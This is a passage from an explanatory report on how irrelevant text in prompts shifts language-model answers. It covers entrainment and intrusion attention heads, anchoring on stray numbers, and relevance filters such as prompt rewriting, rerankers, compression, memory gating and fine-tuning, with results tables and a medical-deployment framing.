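The unrelated text may not have improved reasoning, however. With the standard prompts, Qwen3.5-27B scored at most 41.1% on the science questions, but it scored 85.1% on questions from the same collection in Rodionov and colleagues' experiment. Something about the set-up, such as the length or format of the replies, may have lowered the scores. If so, a prompt that led to brief, correctly formatted answers would raise the score even if it didn't improve the model's reasoning.

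Two other results fit this explanation. On the science questions, gibberish that kept only the answer-format instructions did as well as readable prompts, scoring 55.2% with Qwen3.5-27B. And when Batorski and colleagues took a prompt selected for multiple-choice medical questions and used it on school arithmetic, Olmo scored 14.2% instead of 89.7%. The prompt may have encouraged it to answer with a letter. The main comparison also didn't test the bare question, so it doesn't show how much the unrelated text improves on having no instructions.

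"Distraction" may not fit every effect of irrelevant text in these experiments. The word implies that a model attends to the added text and does worse as a result, but scores can also rise, and a model can dismiss a play as irrelevant and still check its mathematics less. "Shift" is a safer word until there is evidence about the cause.

Maria's soap is a clear case of distraction, because the model used the neighbour's number in its calculation. A tester can detect such cases by first working out what answer the irrelevant number would produce, then counting how often the model gives that answer with and without the added text. Suppose a hospital's model calculates a dose from body weight, and the prompt also contains another patient's weight. If the wrong doses match the other patient's weight, removing that patient's record should fix most of them. If they follow no pattern, the total amount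 of text may be the cause, and removing one record from a long file will probably change little.

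## How irrelevant text changes the computation inside a model

If a wrong answer matches a number in the prompt, the model probably used that number, but the match doesn't show how it got into the calculation. Researchers can investigate this in an open model because they can read and change the model's intermediate values.

### How text reaches the answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for every token in the prompt and updates each list layer by layer. To predict the next token, it uses only the final version of the last token's list. For the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is", that is the list for "is". The model compares this list with a stored pattern for every token in its vocabulary, and each comparison produces a logit, a raw score for that token. It then converts the logits into probabilities:

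P(token) = e^(logit of that token) ÷ sum of e^(logit) over all tokens

A token's probability can therefore fall even if its own logit stays the same. Suppose "Berlin" and "Munich" are the only candidates and Berlin's logit is 2 higher, so its probability is 88%. If Munich's logit rises by 2, Berlin's probability drops to 50%. It would drop just as far if Berlin's logit fell by 2 instead, so researchers look at the logits to tell the two cases apart.

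The list for "is" starts out with no information about Germany. Attention heads bring it there. At each position, a head gives a weight to every token up to that point, extracts some information from each token's list, and adds the weighted total to the current list:

what the head adds = sum of (weight of a token × what the head extracts from it)

A head's weights always sum to 1, so a head that gives more weight to one token must give less to others. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. Other components, called feed-forward blocks, work on one token's list at a time and can add facts associated with that token. Nothing in this design marks a sentence as irrelevant, so any head can give weight to its tokens.

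### Contextual entrainment

The simplest effect of irrelevant text is to make the model more likely to repeat words from that text. *Llama See, Llama Do* named this effect contextual entrainment. GPT-2 XL and four Llama models gave higher logits to tokens that had appeared in the context, whatever their meaning, even to a single random word such as "Promotion". Such a word normally has a probability between 0.00001 and 0.001, and including it in the context could multiply that by 10 to 100.

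Researchers already knew of induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern. If "A B" has appeared and A comes up again, these heads make B more likely to come next. Entrainment can make B more likely even when A doesn't come up again.

Entrainment often isn't enough to change the answer. When Llama 3.1 8B had to name a country's capital after reading a sentence that mentioned a different city, that city rose on average from about 1,757th place among the candidate tokens to 38th, but the right answer stayed first. Entrainment could matter more when two options are almost equally likely, as some were in the drug advertisement study. But the question in that study already named all four drugs, and the entrainment experiments don't show how much effect a second mention has.

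To find the heads responsible, the researchers gave each head a switch and trained the switches to raise the right answer's logit relative to that of the context's word, with a penalty for every head switched off. For capital cities, this selected 36 heads. The distracting sentence raised the wrong city's logit by 4.2 with these heads on, but by only 0.1 with them off. Switching them off barely reduced the model's performance on other tasks.

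Searches on other relations, such as currencies or the colours of fruit, selected different sets of 30 to 110 heads, and the researchers concluded that the heads are specific to the kind of question. That would make a general remedy difficult, but Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, found much more overlap. They selected 80 heads for each of 19 relations and another 80 from a mixture of all of them. On average, the mixed set shared 33 heads with a single-relation set, compared with about six expected by chance. The mixed set reduced entrainment about as well as the sets made for each relation, and it harmed the model's answers less when the prompt contained no distracting text.

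However, switching off the mixed set of heads more than reversed the context's effect. The right answer's lead over the context's word became larger than it had been before the distracting sentence was added, with a score of 1.46 on a scale where 1 means the full lead is restored.

Reducing entrainment also recovers little accuracy. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) measured how much more likely six models were to repeat a whole sentence from the context.

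| Heads switched off | Entrainment | Accuracy with a distracting fact (%) | Accuracy without it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | 60.7 | 77.5 |
| Shared across relations (2–4% of heads) | 1.11 | 64.5 | 75.2 |
| Chosen for each relation | 0.05 | 62.1 | 70.7 |

Entrainment here is the average rise in log-probability per token. Switching off the shared heads almost halved it but recovered less than a quarter of the lost accuracy. Switching off the heads chosen for each relation nearly eliminated entrainment but recovered even less accuracy, partly because losing those heads also harmed the model's ordinary answers, as the last column shows. Even so, copying does not seem to account for most of the lost accuracy.

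### Larger models

*Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models were less influenced by false answers in their context but more influenced by random words. It tested models with between 111 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. When the context stated a false answer, such as Munich for the capital of Germany, the boost to that answer's logit fell from 9.69 in the smallest model to 2.30 in the largest. When the context was a random word, the boost to that word's logit rose from 0.82 to 1.97. Irrelevant sentences showed a similar but weaker upward trend.

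The researchers suggest that larger models are better both at copying patterns and at rejecting claims that conflict with their stored knowledge, but that the second ability does not help with a random word, because there is no claim to reject. They did not look inside the models to check this. In the largest model, the false answer still got a slightly larger boost than the random word, so that model was not yet more vulnerable to noise than to misinformation in this test.

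These were old models, and the trend may not continue. Liu and Chu tested newer ones with up to 72 billion parameters and found that the tendency to repeat a whole sentence mostly fell with size. The tendency to repeat false statements rose slightly, the opposite of the result for single words. In larger models, a sentence in the context also did more to raise the probability of other sentences that did not appear there. The results depend too much on what researchers measure to predict how a much larger model will behave.

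### The intrusion pathway

Entrainment explains why a word in the context gains support, but not why the right answer's logit falls. Berlin's logit, for example, fell by 1.1 when "Computers are useful" came before "The capital of Germany is". In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja and colleagues used five open models with at most 8 billion parameters to try to find out where the lost support goes.

The model seems to keep its information about Germany when the prompt includes an irrelevant sentence. Feed-forward blocks add associated facts to the list for "Germany", and the measured strength of these associations hardly changed when the sentence was added. The blocks also add associations to the list for "Computers", because they do this for words whether or not the words matter to the question.

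Some heads then copy words from the irrelevant sentence to the last position. To confirm this, the researchers replaced the information at one word's position with that of another word while holding the attention weights fixed, and the heads' output moved towards the new word. But stopping eight of these heads from reading the irrelevant text changed the right answer's logit by only about 0.01 or less in four of the five models, so their copying can't explain much of the drop in Berlin's logit.

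Other heads, in the middle layers, attend selectively to possible answers. They give about 1% of their attention to unrelated text and 19% to 27% to a right answer in a suitable sentence. Yet the middle layers still behave differently when irrelevant text is present. The researchers ran each question without added text, recorded what all the attention heads in the middle third of the layers contributed at the last position, and inserted those contributions into the run with added text.

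| Model | Logit change from a short irrelevant text (share restored) | Logit change from a long irrelevant text (share restored) | Logit gain from useful text (share removed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.45 (61%) | −1.88 (54%) | +0.77 (68%) |
| Mistral 7B | −0.71 (57%) | −1.57 (60%) | +0.50 (58%) |
| Pythia 6.9B | −0.53 (90%) | −1.23 (71%) | +0.69 (45%) |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.38 (41%) | −1.72 (53%) | +0.68 (87%) |
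| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.52 (no loss) | −0.48 (none) | +0.96 (33%) |

In four models, the replacement restored 41% to 90% of the lost support for the right answer, but it also removed 45% to 87% of the benefit of a sentence that contained the answer. In Qwen2.5 7B, however, a short irrelevant text raised support for the right answer, and the replacement did not reverse the loss caused by a long one.

The method is useful for diagnosis but not as a practical filter, because it requires running the question without the irrelevant text, and anyone who can do that can use the answer from that run. It does show that much of the damage passes through the middle layers. Just stopping the same heads from reading the irrelevant text raised the right answer's logit by at most 0.17, so most of the damage probably reaches them indirectly, through lists that earlier layers have already changed.

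### Finding the heads that lose support

To find individual heads involved in the loss, Kukreja and colleagues gave each one a score:

intrusion score = average of (attention to the irrelevant text × fall in the head's direct support for the right answer)

A rise in support counts as zero. For example, a head that gives half its attention to the irrelevant text while its support falls by 0.6 scores 0.3 on that question. The researchers call the highest-scoring heads intrusion heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, 17 of the top 20 are in the last third of the layers.

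The score selects heads whose support for the right answer falls, so the source of the fall is more informative than the fall itself. In GPT-2 XL, the selected heads' support fell by 2.95, of which only 0.04 came directly from the irrelevant text. Almost all the rest came from weaker contributions by the question, mainly the words that name the subject and the relation, such as "Germany" and "capital". The irrelevant text mostly added support for the words it contains. The model can therefore keep its information about Germany but pass less of it on to the place where it produces the answer.

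Attention weights sum to 1, so any weight the sentence about computers gains must come from other parts of the text. In GPT-2 XL and Qwen, some of it came from words in the question, which may partly explain the result in those models. In Llama and Mistral, nearly all of it came from a marker at the start of the text, which heads often attend to by default. The selected heads' support for the right answer also fell by only 0.06 and 0.07 in those two models.

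Another test also supports this explanation, most strongly in GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. The researchers replaced the outputs of the top 20 heads with those the same heads had produced for the question alone. With a short irrelevant text, this restored 93% of the lost logit in GPT-2 XL, but only 24% in Llama and 18% in Mistral, so most of the loss in those two models remains unexplained.

Kukreja and colleagues consider these heads distinct from the entrainment heads because none of Llama's top 20 is among the 36 that promote the wrong capital city. That is weak evidence, since two unrelated sets of these sizes would share no heads about half the time. The difference in location is more convincing, as only three of the 36 entrainment heads are in the last third of the layers.

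### Masking ten heads

The intrusion heads also carry useful information from the question, so the researchers left them on and masked only the context. At the last position, the mask stops about ten heads per model, roughly 1% of the total, from reading the context. The model automatically shifts the blocked attention to everything else the head reads, which strengthens the question's contribution. If a head gave 20% of its attention to the context, its other weights grow by a quarter, because 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25.

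They chose the heads once, using simple factual questions, and then tested the mask on four models and four tasks. Two tasks were arithmetic with irrelevant statements, one required combining facts from two Wikipedia passages, and one used medical research abstracts. On average, the mask recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to irrelevant text. On GSM-IC, irrelevant sentences cut Mistral's accuracy from 66% to 38%, and the mask raised it to 51%. Masking the 20 highest-scoring heads recovered only 31% on average, probably because some of them also attend to useful context.

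The 57% may be slightly too high. It includes a recovery of 63% on the medical abstracts, but the average over all nine conditions where accuracy fell and the results are complete is 45%, which would lower the overall figure to about 52%. The mask also had no effect on some models when the prompt contained two irrelevant abstracts. In one case, adding an abstract had raised Pythia's accuracy from 62% to 66%, and the mask lowered it to 57%.

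It is also unclear why the mask works. On factual questions, the kind used to find the heads, a short irrelevant text lowered the right answer's logit in Llama by 1.45, and masking ten heads raised it by only 0.009, less than 1% of the loss. It is therefore surprising that the mask recovered more than half of the lost accuracy on other tasks. Small effects may build up as the model writes a long solution, or irrelevant text may interfere with those tasks in a different way. Masking ten random heads on the same tasks would help show how much the choice of heads matters.

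For comparison, the researchers replaced the whole list at the last position with the one from a run without irrelevant text, which recovered 98% of the lost accuracy. This is not strong evidence that they had found the source of the problem, because they made the replacement very late, at layer 30 in Llama. By then the model has done most of the computation for choosing a token, so the replacement comes close to copying the answer from the other run.

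Masking does little harm when the context is useful. In a test on factual questions, masking 20 heads, chosen to exclude those most involved in reading useful context, lowered the probability of the right answer by at most about 2% of its value. Masking is less safe when a prompt mixes useful and irrelevant text, as most real prompts do. With mixed prompts, masking the whole context reduced support for the right answer in Llama, Mistral and Qwen. The researchers also tried masking only the irrelevant part, but that requires some other way to identify it. A hospital would also need access to the model's internal calculations, which companies that offer models over the internet generally do not provide.

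### Following an irrelevant number

Irrelevant numbers can pull a model's estimate towards themselves even when the model doesn't repeat them. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) looked for the parts of a model that carry this effect. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine numerical options and put a sentence about a slot machine before each one. The sentence contained a low number, a high number, or a row of Xs that took up as many tokens as the number. In one question, the right answer was 27 days and the slot machine showed 15 or 49.

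The researchers measured the right option's lead over the option that matched the slot machine:

lead = logit of the right option − logit of the matching option

The lead shrank in all four models, by 0.1 to 0.3 on average in Llama 3.1 8B and by 3.7 to 7.1 in the instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5 7B. To trace the effect, the researchers ranked the connections between components by how much they seemed to contribute to it. They then kept the highest-ranked connections at their values from the run with Xs, set everything else to its values from the run with a number, and measured how much of the lead remained.

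Small sets of connections preserved the lead much better than small sets of whole components did. This suggests that the number's influence follows particular routes through components that also have other functions, though connections are finer units than components, so we would expect them to do better anyway. About two thirds of the top connections were the same for low and high numbers, and a set found with low numbers worked almost as well for high ones, so a single intervention might reduce both effects.

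But it might not work on another model. The important connections were mostly in the earlier layers in Llama and in the middle and later layers in Qwen. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* also found that the number mattered only before the middle layers, but it tested a Llama model, so that result may not apply more widely. Instruction training changed the routes too. For low numbers, the top 5% of connections in the basic Qwen model preserved 92% of the lead, but those chosen from the instruction-trained version preserved only 29%. A developer who finds such a route would have to look for it again after further training.

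The slot machine's number was always one of the nine options, so the model may have favoured that number simply because it appeared twice in the prompt. That would be closer to entrainment than to a change in the model's estimate. Using slot machine numbers that are not among the options would distinguish the two.

### What copying cannot explain

Zhang and colleagues placed pseudo-words before exam questions and found that they changed the answers of much larger models, even though they had almost no overlap with the questions or answers. The researchers conclude that copying driven by shared words can't be the whole explanation. Kukreja and colleagues observed weaker contributions from the question. These don't depend on shared words, so they might play a part, but nobody has shown that the same heads are responsible.

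The two studies also measured different effects. Pseudo-words improved some answers and worsened others, whereas the intrusion score counts only losses of support, so a head that helps on half of the questions and hurts on the other half would look purely harmful. Calculating a matching score for gains, on the same questions and with pseudo-words as the added text, would show whether the same heads produce both effects.

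The detailed results come from small models that mostly had to supply a single word or letter. The models hospitals are likely to use are much larger, have had more training and often reason at length before answering. They may have similar attention heads, but outsiders cannot check this unless the models' weights are public.

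## Filtering out irrelevant information and checking the filter

A hospital without access to its model's internals can still control the model's input. A relevance filter is any step that removes irrelevant material, or reduces its influence, before or while the model answers. It may be one sentence in the prompt, a second model that discards documents, or further training. Masking attention heads is also a filter, but it requires an open model.

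A filter can fail by leaving irrelevant material in or by removing something the answer needs. Experiments that add irrelevant text and report only how far accuracy recovers after filtering mostly reveal the first kind of error.

### Instructions and the order of the prompt

Telling the model to ignore irrelevant information takes almost no effort, but the results are inconsistent. On GSM-IC, such an instruction recovered about a quarter of the lost accuracy. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Large Language Models*, tried it on school problems with additions that were more misleading, such as a shirt seller's opinion about how many shirts to sell per day. The instruction lowered accuracy in seven of eight comparisons, which covered two versions of GPT-3.5 and four ways of prompting. The researchers suspect that the added sentences were so close to the problem's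 topic that the models also ignored useful facts.

Newer models also respond unevenly to instructions to ignore or question irrelevant information. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that telling models to ignore morally irrelevant circumstances did not reliably reduce their effect, and increased it in two small models, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B. In *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026), however, telling models to be critical of the added material reduced the average negative shift in their decisions by about 37%.

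A smaller shift can mislead, however, if the instruction also changes the baseline. Suppose a model recommends a treatment 70% of the time without the added material and 50% of the time with it. With the instruction, the rates are 62% and 50%. The shift has shrunk from 20 points to 12, but the model still recommends the treatment 50% of the time when the material is present. A tester should therefore report all four rates.

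Putting the question before the documents is just as easy and seems more dependable. Attention heads read only earlier tokens, so a question placed last can't influence how the model first processes the documents. Liu, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Tackling the Inherent Difficulty of Noise Filtering in RAG*, compared the two orders on five question sets, using prompts that mixed useful documents with distracting ones. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model documents from a search to help it answer.) Accuracy was higher with the question first in 27 of 30 comparisons across six models, and GPT-4o gained about 3 points on average. Models that reason at length may gain less, because they can go back to the documents after reading the question.

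### Rewriting the prompt before answering

Telling a model to ignore irrelevant text leaves that text in the prompt, where it can still have an effect, but rewriting the prompt can remove it. In 2023 Jason Weston and Sainbayar Sukhbaatar proposed System 2 Attention, named after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for slow, deliberate thinking. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) describes how the model first rewrites the prompt to keep only the relevant material, then answers the rewritten version. This worked better than ordinary prompting on factual questions, arithmetic problems and long-form writing, but the models of that time are long out of date.

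Jiang and colleagues divided the work further in a method they call analysis-to-filtration prompting. The model breaks a problem into clauses, judges whether each is relevant and gives its reasons. It then rewrites the problem without the irrelevant clauses and solves the new version. Combined with step-by-step reasoning, the method raised the accuracy of one GPT-3.5 model from 50.2% to 74.9%, compared with 79.3% on the original problems. Another version of GPT-3.5 improved only from 55.2% to 64.8%, compared with 77.8% on the originals. The method recovered 85% of the accuracy lost to irrelevant information in the first model and 42% in the second.

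Deleting the irrelevant text helped because a model can recognise such text and still be swayed by it. The second model failed some problems only because of an added sentence. When asked separately, it could identify that sentence in 70% of those cases. Qwen3-32B likewise labelled Shakespeare's plays irrelevant but still checked its mathematics less.

The analysis step found the irrelevant sentence in 79% of problems and picked out something else in 2.2%. Every problem contained exactly one irrelevant sentence, so the low rate of wrongful deletion may not hold for problems without one. The researchers give no results for such problems, where a model told to look for irrelevant information might delete a fact it needs. A hospital would have to test this, since many of its requests may contain nothing irrelevant.

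*Remembered as Brief* (2026) tests a similar two-step idea on current models. An assistant that has stored a user's preference for short answers may leave out facts the user needs to make a decision. The researchers first tried a one-line instruction, and then a two-stage answer in which the model decides what it must say before deciding how to say it.

| Model | Critical facts missing with the stored preference (%) | With a one-line instruction (%) | With a two-stage answer (%) |
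|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 68 | 58 | 44 |
| DeepSeek | 47 | 31 | 19 |
| GLM | 37 | 26 | 16 |
| Luna | 26 | 26 | 17 |
| Haiku | 23 | 13 | 10 |

The two-stage answer did better than the instruction in every model, though the difference for Haiku could be chance. Even so, the models left out critical facts 7 to 28 points more often than they did without the stored preference. The instruction mainly made them admit that something was missing. Gemini's rate of leaving facts out without warning fell from 54% to 5%, so users would at least know more often to ask for more. A preference for brevity is relevant to how a model should answer, so this tests whether models give a relevant fact too much weight, not whether they respond to an irrelevant one.

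Rewriting takes at least one more model call, and for a long medical record the model has to write out most of the record again. The model doing the rewriting also reads the irrelevant text, which may affect what it keeps.

### Scoring, dropping and shortening passages

When the extra material comes from a search, the operator can filter it passage by passage. Many search systems pick passages by comparing vectors. A reranker instead processes the question and a passage together and scores the pair. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends reranking only the top 20 to 100 results, because it is more accurate than comparing vectors but too slow for a whole collection. The software then keeps the few passages with the highest scores, preferably with a minimum score so that it can reject them all if none qualifies.

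A frontier model may not rerank passages much better than a small specialised model. *Re3Rank* (2026) gave GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna a question with 50 candidate passages and asked for the ten most useful. Their rankings differed only slightly in quality from those of a reranker built on open models with a few billion parameters. The frontier models took 5.2 and 11.0 seconds per question. A 4-billion-parameter version of the reranker took 0.81 seconds, but it processed questions in batches and would be slower for a single user. The comparison was run once and measured only the rankings, so it doesn't show whether the final answers would be equally good.

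Compression shortens the passages themselves. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) describes LLMLingua as a method that uses a small language model to find and delete tokens that carry little information. A token carries more information in this sense if it is harder to predict, whether or not it is relevant. A patient's file number is hard to predict, so a compressor that ignored the question would tend to keep it even when the question has nothing to do with it.

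Other compressors have a model write a summary, which can introduce errors. *EffComp* (2026) gives an example where two compressors produced false or irrelevant text, and the model then answered wrongly. Two others produced text that was faithful to the documents, one using 88 tokens and the other 758. The researchers chose this example to illustrate their own method succeeding, so it doesn't show how common such failures are.

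Copying out the relevant sentences avoids invented text but still loses material. Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026), in *LLMs as Assessors*, gave GPT-4.1-mini Wikipedia articles known to be relevant to a query and asked it to extract the relevant parts. In one collection, it recovered 67% to 81% of the text human assessors had highlighted, depending on the examples in the prompt. Only 58% to 62% of what it extracted had been highlighted. It was less precise when the relevant text was in several separate places.

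Sometimes the best choice is to drop every passage. In an experiment in *LLM-Oriented Information Retrieval* (Dai, Rao and colleagues, 2026), Llama 2 7B answered 23.6% of 500 questions correctly without any passages, but only 8.0% when all the passages were irrelevant. The model dates from 2023, so we can't infer the size of the effect in current systems from this result. The Corrective RAG method handles such cases by using a small evaluator to grade the search results. If the evaluator's confidence is low, the system searches the web or refines what it has found.

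### Deciding whether to use a stored memory

Similarity is a poor test of whether a stored fact about a user is relevant, as the sleep-audio request showed. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) included questions that only appeared to concern a user's interests. For these questions, one memory system retrieved facts with an average similarity of about 80%, though none of them should have affected the answer. A filter that removed only dissimilar facts would have let most of them through.

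The researchers then tested five filters between the lookup and the answer, including a reminder to check relevance, self-criticism and compression. With GPT-4o-mini, the stronger filters improved the score for avoiding overuse by up to 20%, but lowered the score on a separate test of useful memory by up to 8.5%. The gentler filters preserved useful memory but improved the overuse score by at most 6.7%. None came close to the overuse score of the same model without memory, but that comparison is hardly fair because a model without memory can't make good use of it either.

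A better gate would consider what the user is trying to do. When a stored preference didn't belong in the answer, people correctly ignored it 86% of the time in a test by Feng and colleagues. GPT-5 did so only 12% of the time, even when reminded to judge whether the preference applied. Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest model tested, did worst, at 6%, which doesn't fit the researchers' conclusion that more capable models are worse at this.

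The gate, RP-Reasoner, has the model generate several interpretations of a request, some involving the stored preference and some not. It ranks them by how naturally a user who meant each one would have used those words, and separately by how likely this user is to want it. It then picks the interpretation with the best combined rank. For example, someone who wanted music with a strong rhythm would be unlikely to ask for audio to fall asleep to, so that interpretation ranks low on wording even though it matches the user's taste.

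On problem cases from a commercial assistant, a model with no special prompting handled 54.8% of stored preferences correctly. A bare reminder lowered this to 24.1%, while RP-Reasoner raised it to 83.4%. The researchers say their method resolved about 80% of the bad cases, but that figure seems to include preferences the model already handled correctly. Compared with no special prompting, the method eliminated about 63% of the errors. The share of cases in which the model handled every preference correctly rose from 48.2% to 73.4%.

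A memory can also be relevant but out of date. *CALM* (2026) describes a gate that combines four scores: the memory's similarity to the request, whether it is still valid, whether it fits the request's time and conditions, and the risk of a conflict. In its untrained form, the gate weights them equally. Because it considers the request's time, the gate could accept an old address for a question about last year but reject it for a delivery today.

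Coding assistants can apply firmer rules, such as rejecting a memory from another project or one that a newer memory has replaced. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026) includes a gate that applies such rules, but its benefit is unknown. The study did not compare it with a gate based on similarity alone, and no condition produced any harmful memories for the rules to prevent.

A system can also filter facts before storing them. *Learning Personalized Memory Gating from Delayed One-Sided Feedback* (2026) treats a fact as worth keeping if a later request retrieves it and it helps with the answer. But a discarded fact can't be retrieved, so the system never learns whether it would have helped. A penicillin allergy might not matter for years, so a hospital should exempt such facts from any filter that learns from use.

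In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to their own questions. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 wrote the answers, with and without the person's stored facts.

| Instruction about using memories | Preferred the answer with memories (%) | Preferred the answer without (%) | No preference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only if they would meaningfully improve the answer | 43.3 | 40.6 | 16.1 |
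| Where relevant and appropriate | 38.7 | 41.9 | 19.4 |
| Whenever possible | 34.6 | 49.3 | 16.2 |

Caution seems to help, but the advantage for memories in the first row is small enough that it could be due to chance. The researchers also selected questions for which memories changed the answer substantially, so the results don't describe everyday requests. Automated judges chose the personalised answers more often than users did, so a memory gate tuned on those judges' choices would let too much through.

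### Training on prompts that contain noise

The most expensive option is to train the model to ignore irrelevant text. In a 2024 paper, Yoran and colleagues fine-tuned a model (trained it further) to cope with distracting documents. This approach works in simple settings. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) describes a model that learned to add numbers even though passages of Shakespeare surrounded the sums in its training data. Its accuracy fell only slightly as the share of Shakespeare grew.

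Liu and colleagues argue that filtering is inherently hard and that ordinary fine-tuning is badly suited to it. Their example is the text "Alice and Bob are running, Bob is exhausted" with the question "How does Bob feel?" To recognise that "exhausted" is relevant, a model has to connect it with "Bob" in the text and with "Bob" and "feel" in the question. Attention compares tokens only in pairs, so the model needs several layers to combine this information. They conclude that small models can't filter well.

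Their proof covers only a model with a single layer. Such a model fails, leaving aside constant factors, when

m × p × H < n × b ÷ log(log n)

Here m is the length of each token's list of numbers, p is the precision of those numbers in bits, H is the number of attention heads, n is the number of tokens in the text, and b is the number of bits needed to judge relevance. Practical filters have more than one layer, and for those the paper relies on a conjecture that a model's depth, width, list length or precision must grow as some power of n. The conjecture doesn't specify the power. If it were 0.5, a text of 10,000 tokens would require a size of about 100, again ignoring constant factors, and even small models have lists longer than that. So the conjecture could be true without ruling out any particular small filter.

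The proof also concerns a harder task than reading ordinary sentences. It assumes that any tokens could belong together, while grammar usually shows which words do. One layer can attach "Bob" to "exhausted", and a later layer can compare the result with the question, so each step only needs to relate pairs. The researchers didn't test any small filters, and the good reranker results in *Re3Rank* count somewhat against their claim. But those rerankers have billions of parameters, and the researchers accept that a model with 8 billion should be large enough.

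The argument about fine-tuning starts from what an ideal filter would do to the attention scores, the numbers that a model converts into attention weights. It would remove the irrelevant tokens and leave the balance among the relevant ones unchanged. Reducing one token's weight to 1% of its former size, relative to the others, means lowering its score by ln(100) ≈ 4.6. Meanwhile, if the weights of the relevant tokens are to stay within a fraction ε of their ideal values, the changes to their scores can differ by no more than about

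ln(1 ÷ (1 − ε))

which is 0.05 for an error of 5%. Training thus has to make a large change to some scores and an almost uniform change to the rest.

This describes what training must achieve, but doesn't prove that training can't achieve it. If earlier layers have already marked which tokens are relevant, training could add the same amount to every marked token. The original balance among relevant tokens may also not be the best one for answering the question.

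The researchers' own method passes each change x through a function before adding it to the attention score. For positive x, the function returns the larger of x and ξ × tanh(x), where ξ is a constant such as 5. For negative x, it returns the smaller of the two. The tanh curve is steep near zero and levels off at 1, so small positive and negative changes end up far apart, which separates relevant tokens from irrelevant ones. Moderately large changes end up close together. With ξ = 5, changes of 2 and 4 become 4.82 and 5.00.

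| Model and documents | No fine-tuning (%) | Ordinary fine-tuning (%) | New method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, useful documents plus three distracting ones | 50.2 | 72.0 | 74.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top five search results | 24.7 | 40.7 | 42.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, top five search results | 23.2 | 36.6 | 39.1 |
| Mistral 7B, top five search results | 31.5 | 44.1 | 45.7 |

The figures are average accuracy over the five question sets. The new method was better every time, but in the first row ordinary fine-tuning alone achieved about 91% of the total gain, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that ordinary fine-tuning is often ineffective.

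Some of the gain may come from the models learning what kinds of questions and answers to expect, rather than from filtering. The models trained on up to 7,000 questions from each of the collections used to test them, and ordinary fine-tuning raised Llama's accuracy on one collection from 53.7% to 95.3%. Training another model on the same questions without the distracting documents would show how much of the gain came from learning to ignore those documents.

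Fine-tuning requires examples and computing power, and a hospital would have to repeat it whenever it changed models. The benefit may also not carry over to new prompts. Aggarwal found that an unfamiliar format disrupted the small model trained to decline unpredictable questions. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which specially designed training helped modern models less than older ones.

### How well models judge relevance

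Many of these filters depend on a model's judgment of whether a passage is relevant, and two 2026 studies seem to disagree about how that judgment goes wrong. In *Why Large Language Models can Secretly Outperform Embedding Similarity in Information Retrieval*, Benescu and de Jong (2026) found that GPT-5.1 rated short web passages as more relevant on average than people did. On a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a perfect answer), the average rating was 0.79 from people, 1.03 from GPT-5.1 without reasoning and 1.23 from GPT-5.1 with reasoning.

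In 94 cases, GPT-5.1 with reasoning gave a 3 where people had given a 0. The researchers reread these and concluded that the human rating was wrong in 89 of them. They are convincing about a passage that mentions "one slice of cheese instead of two", since it does answer a question about the difference between two hamburgers. They are less convincing when they accept a passage about a voting share that rose "monotonically" as an example of a monotonic function. They also reread only cases where the model's rating was higher, so they wouldn't have found passages that it wrongly rejected.

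Saha and colleagues asked models to judge whether whole Wikipedia articles were relevant, answering yes or no. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 90% of the relevant articles but rejected only 30% of the irrelevant ones that search engines had ranked highest. GPT-4.1-mini accepted 61% and rejected 78%, and GPT-4o-mini accepted 57% and rejected 81%. The researchers conclude that more capable models are stricter. But they tested only three small models, and they treat GPT-4o-mini as more advanced than GPT-4.1-mini, which is newer.

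Text length probably explains part of the disagreement. Human assessors counted an article as relevant if they had highlighted any part of it, even one paragraph in a very long article. A model can easily miss that paragraph, or classify the article as irrelevant because the rest of it is about something else. A model has much less to overlook in a short passage.

The scales differ too. Where GPT-5.1 rated passages higher than people did, much of the difference came from passages that it rated 1 and people rated 0. A 1 means that a passage is related but doesn't answer the question, so a filter that kept only passages rated 2 or 3 would discard these passages under either rating. The same model could therefore rate short passages higher than people do and still reject too many long documents. Testing one model on both lengths, with the same definition of relevance, would show whether it does.

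The filter's prompt should spell out that definition. In *LLM-Assisted Pseudo-Relevance Feedback*, Otero and Parapar (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B choose the documents from which a search engine would draw extra search terms. Given only a short query, Llama generally produced worse searches than MonoT5, a model trained specifically to judge relevance. Adding an explanation of what counted as relevant improved the main measure of search quality by 11% to 23% and put Llama ahead in most comparisons. The prompt for a hospital's filter should likewise state which treatments the doctor is choosing between and what kinds of facts could affect the choice.

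### Accepting or rejecting a filter

Evaluating a filter requires measuring both the share of relevant passages it keeps and the share of irrelevant ones it removes. Suppose a search returns 20 relevant and 80 irrelevant passages, and the filter classifies 90% of each kind correctly. It keeps 18 relevant passages and 8 irrelevant ones, which raises the relevant share from 20% to 69%. But if the answer needs three particular passages and the filter's errors are independent, it keeps all three only about 73% of the time (0.9³).

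The next table applies the same calculation to the rates that Saha and colleagues measured on whole articles.

| Filter | Relevant items kept (of 20) | Irrelevant items kept (of 80) | Chance that three needed items all survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time on each kind | 18 | 8 | 73% |
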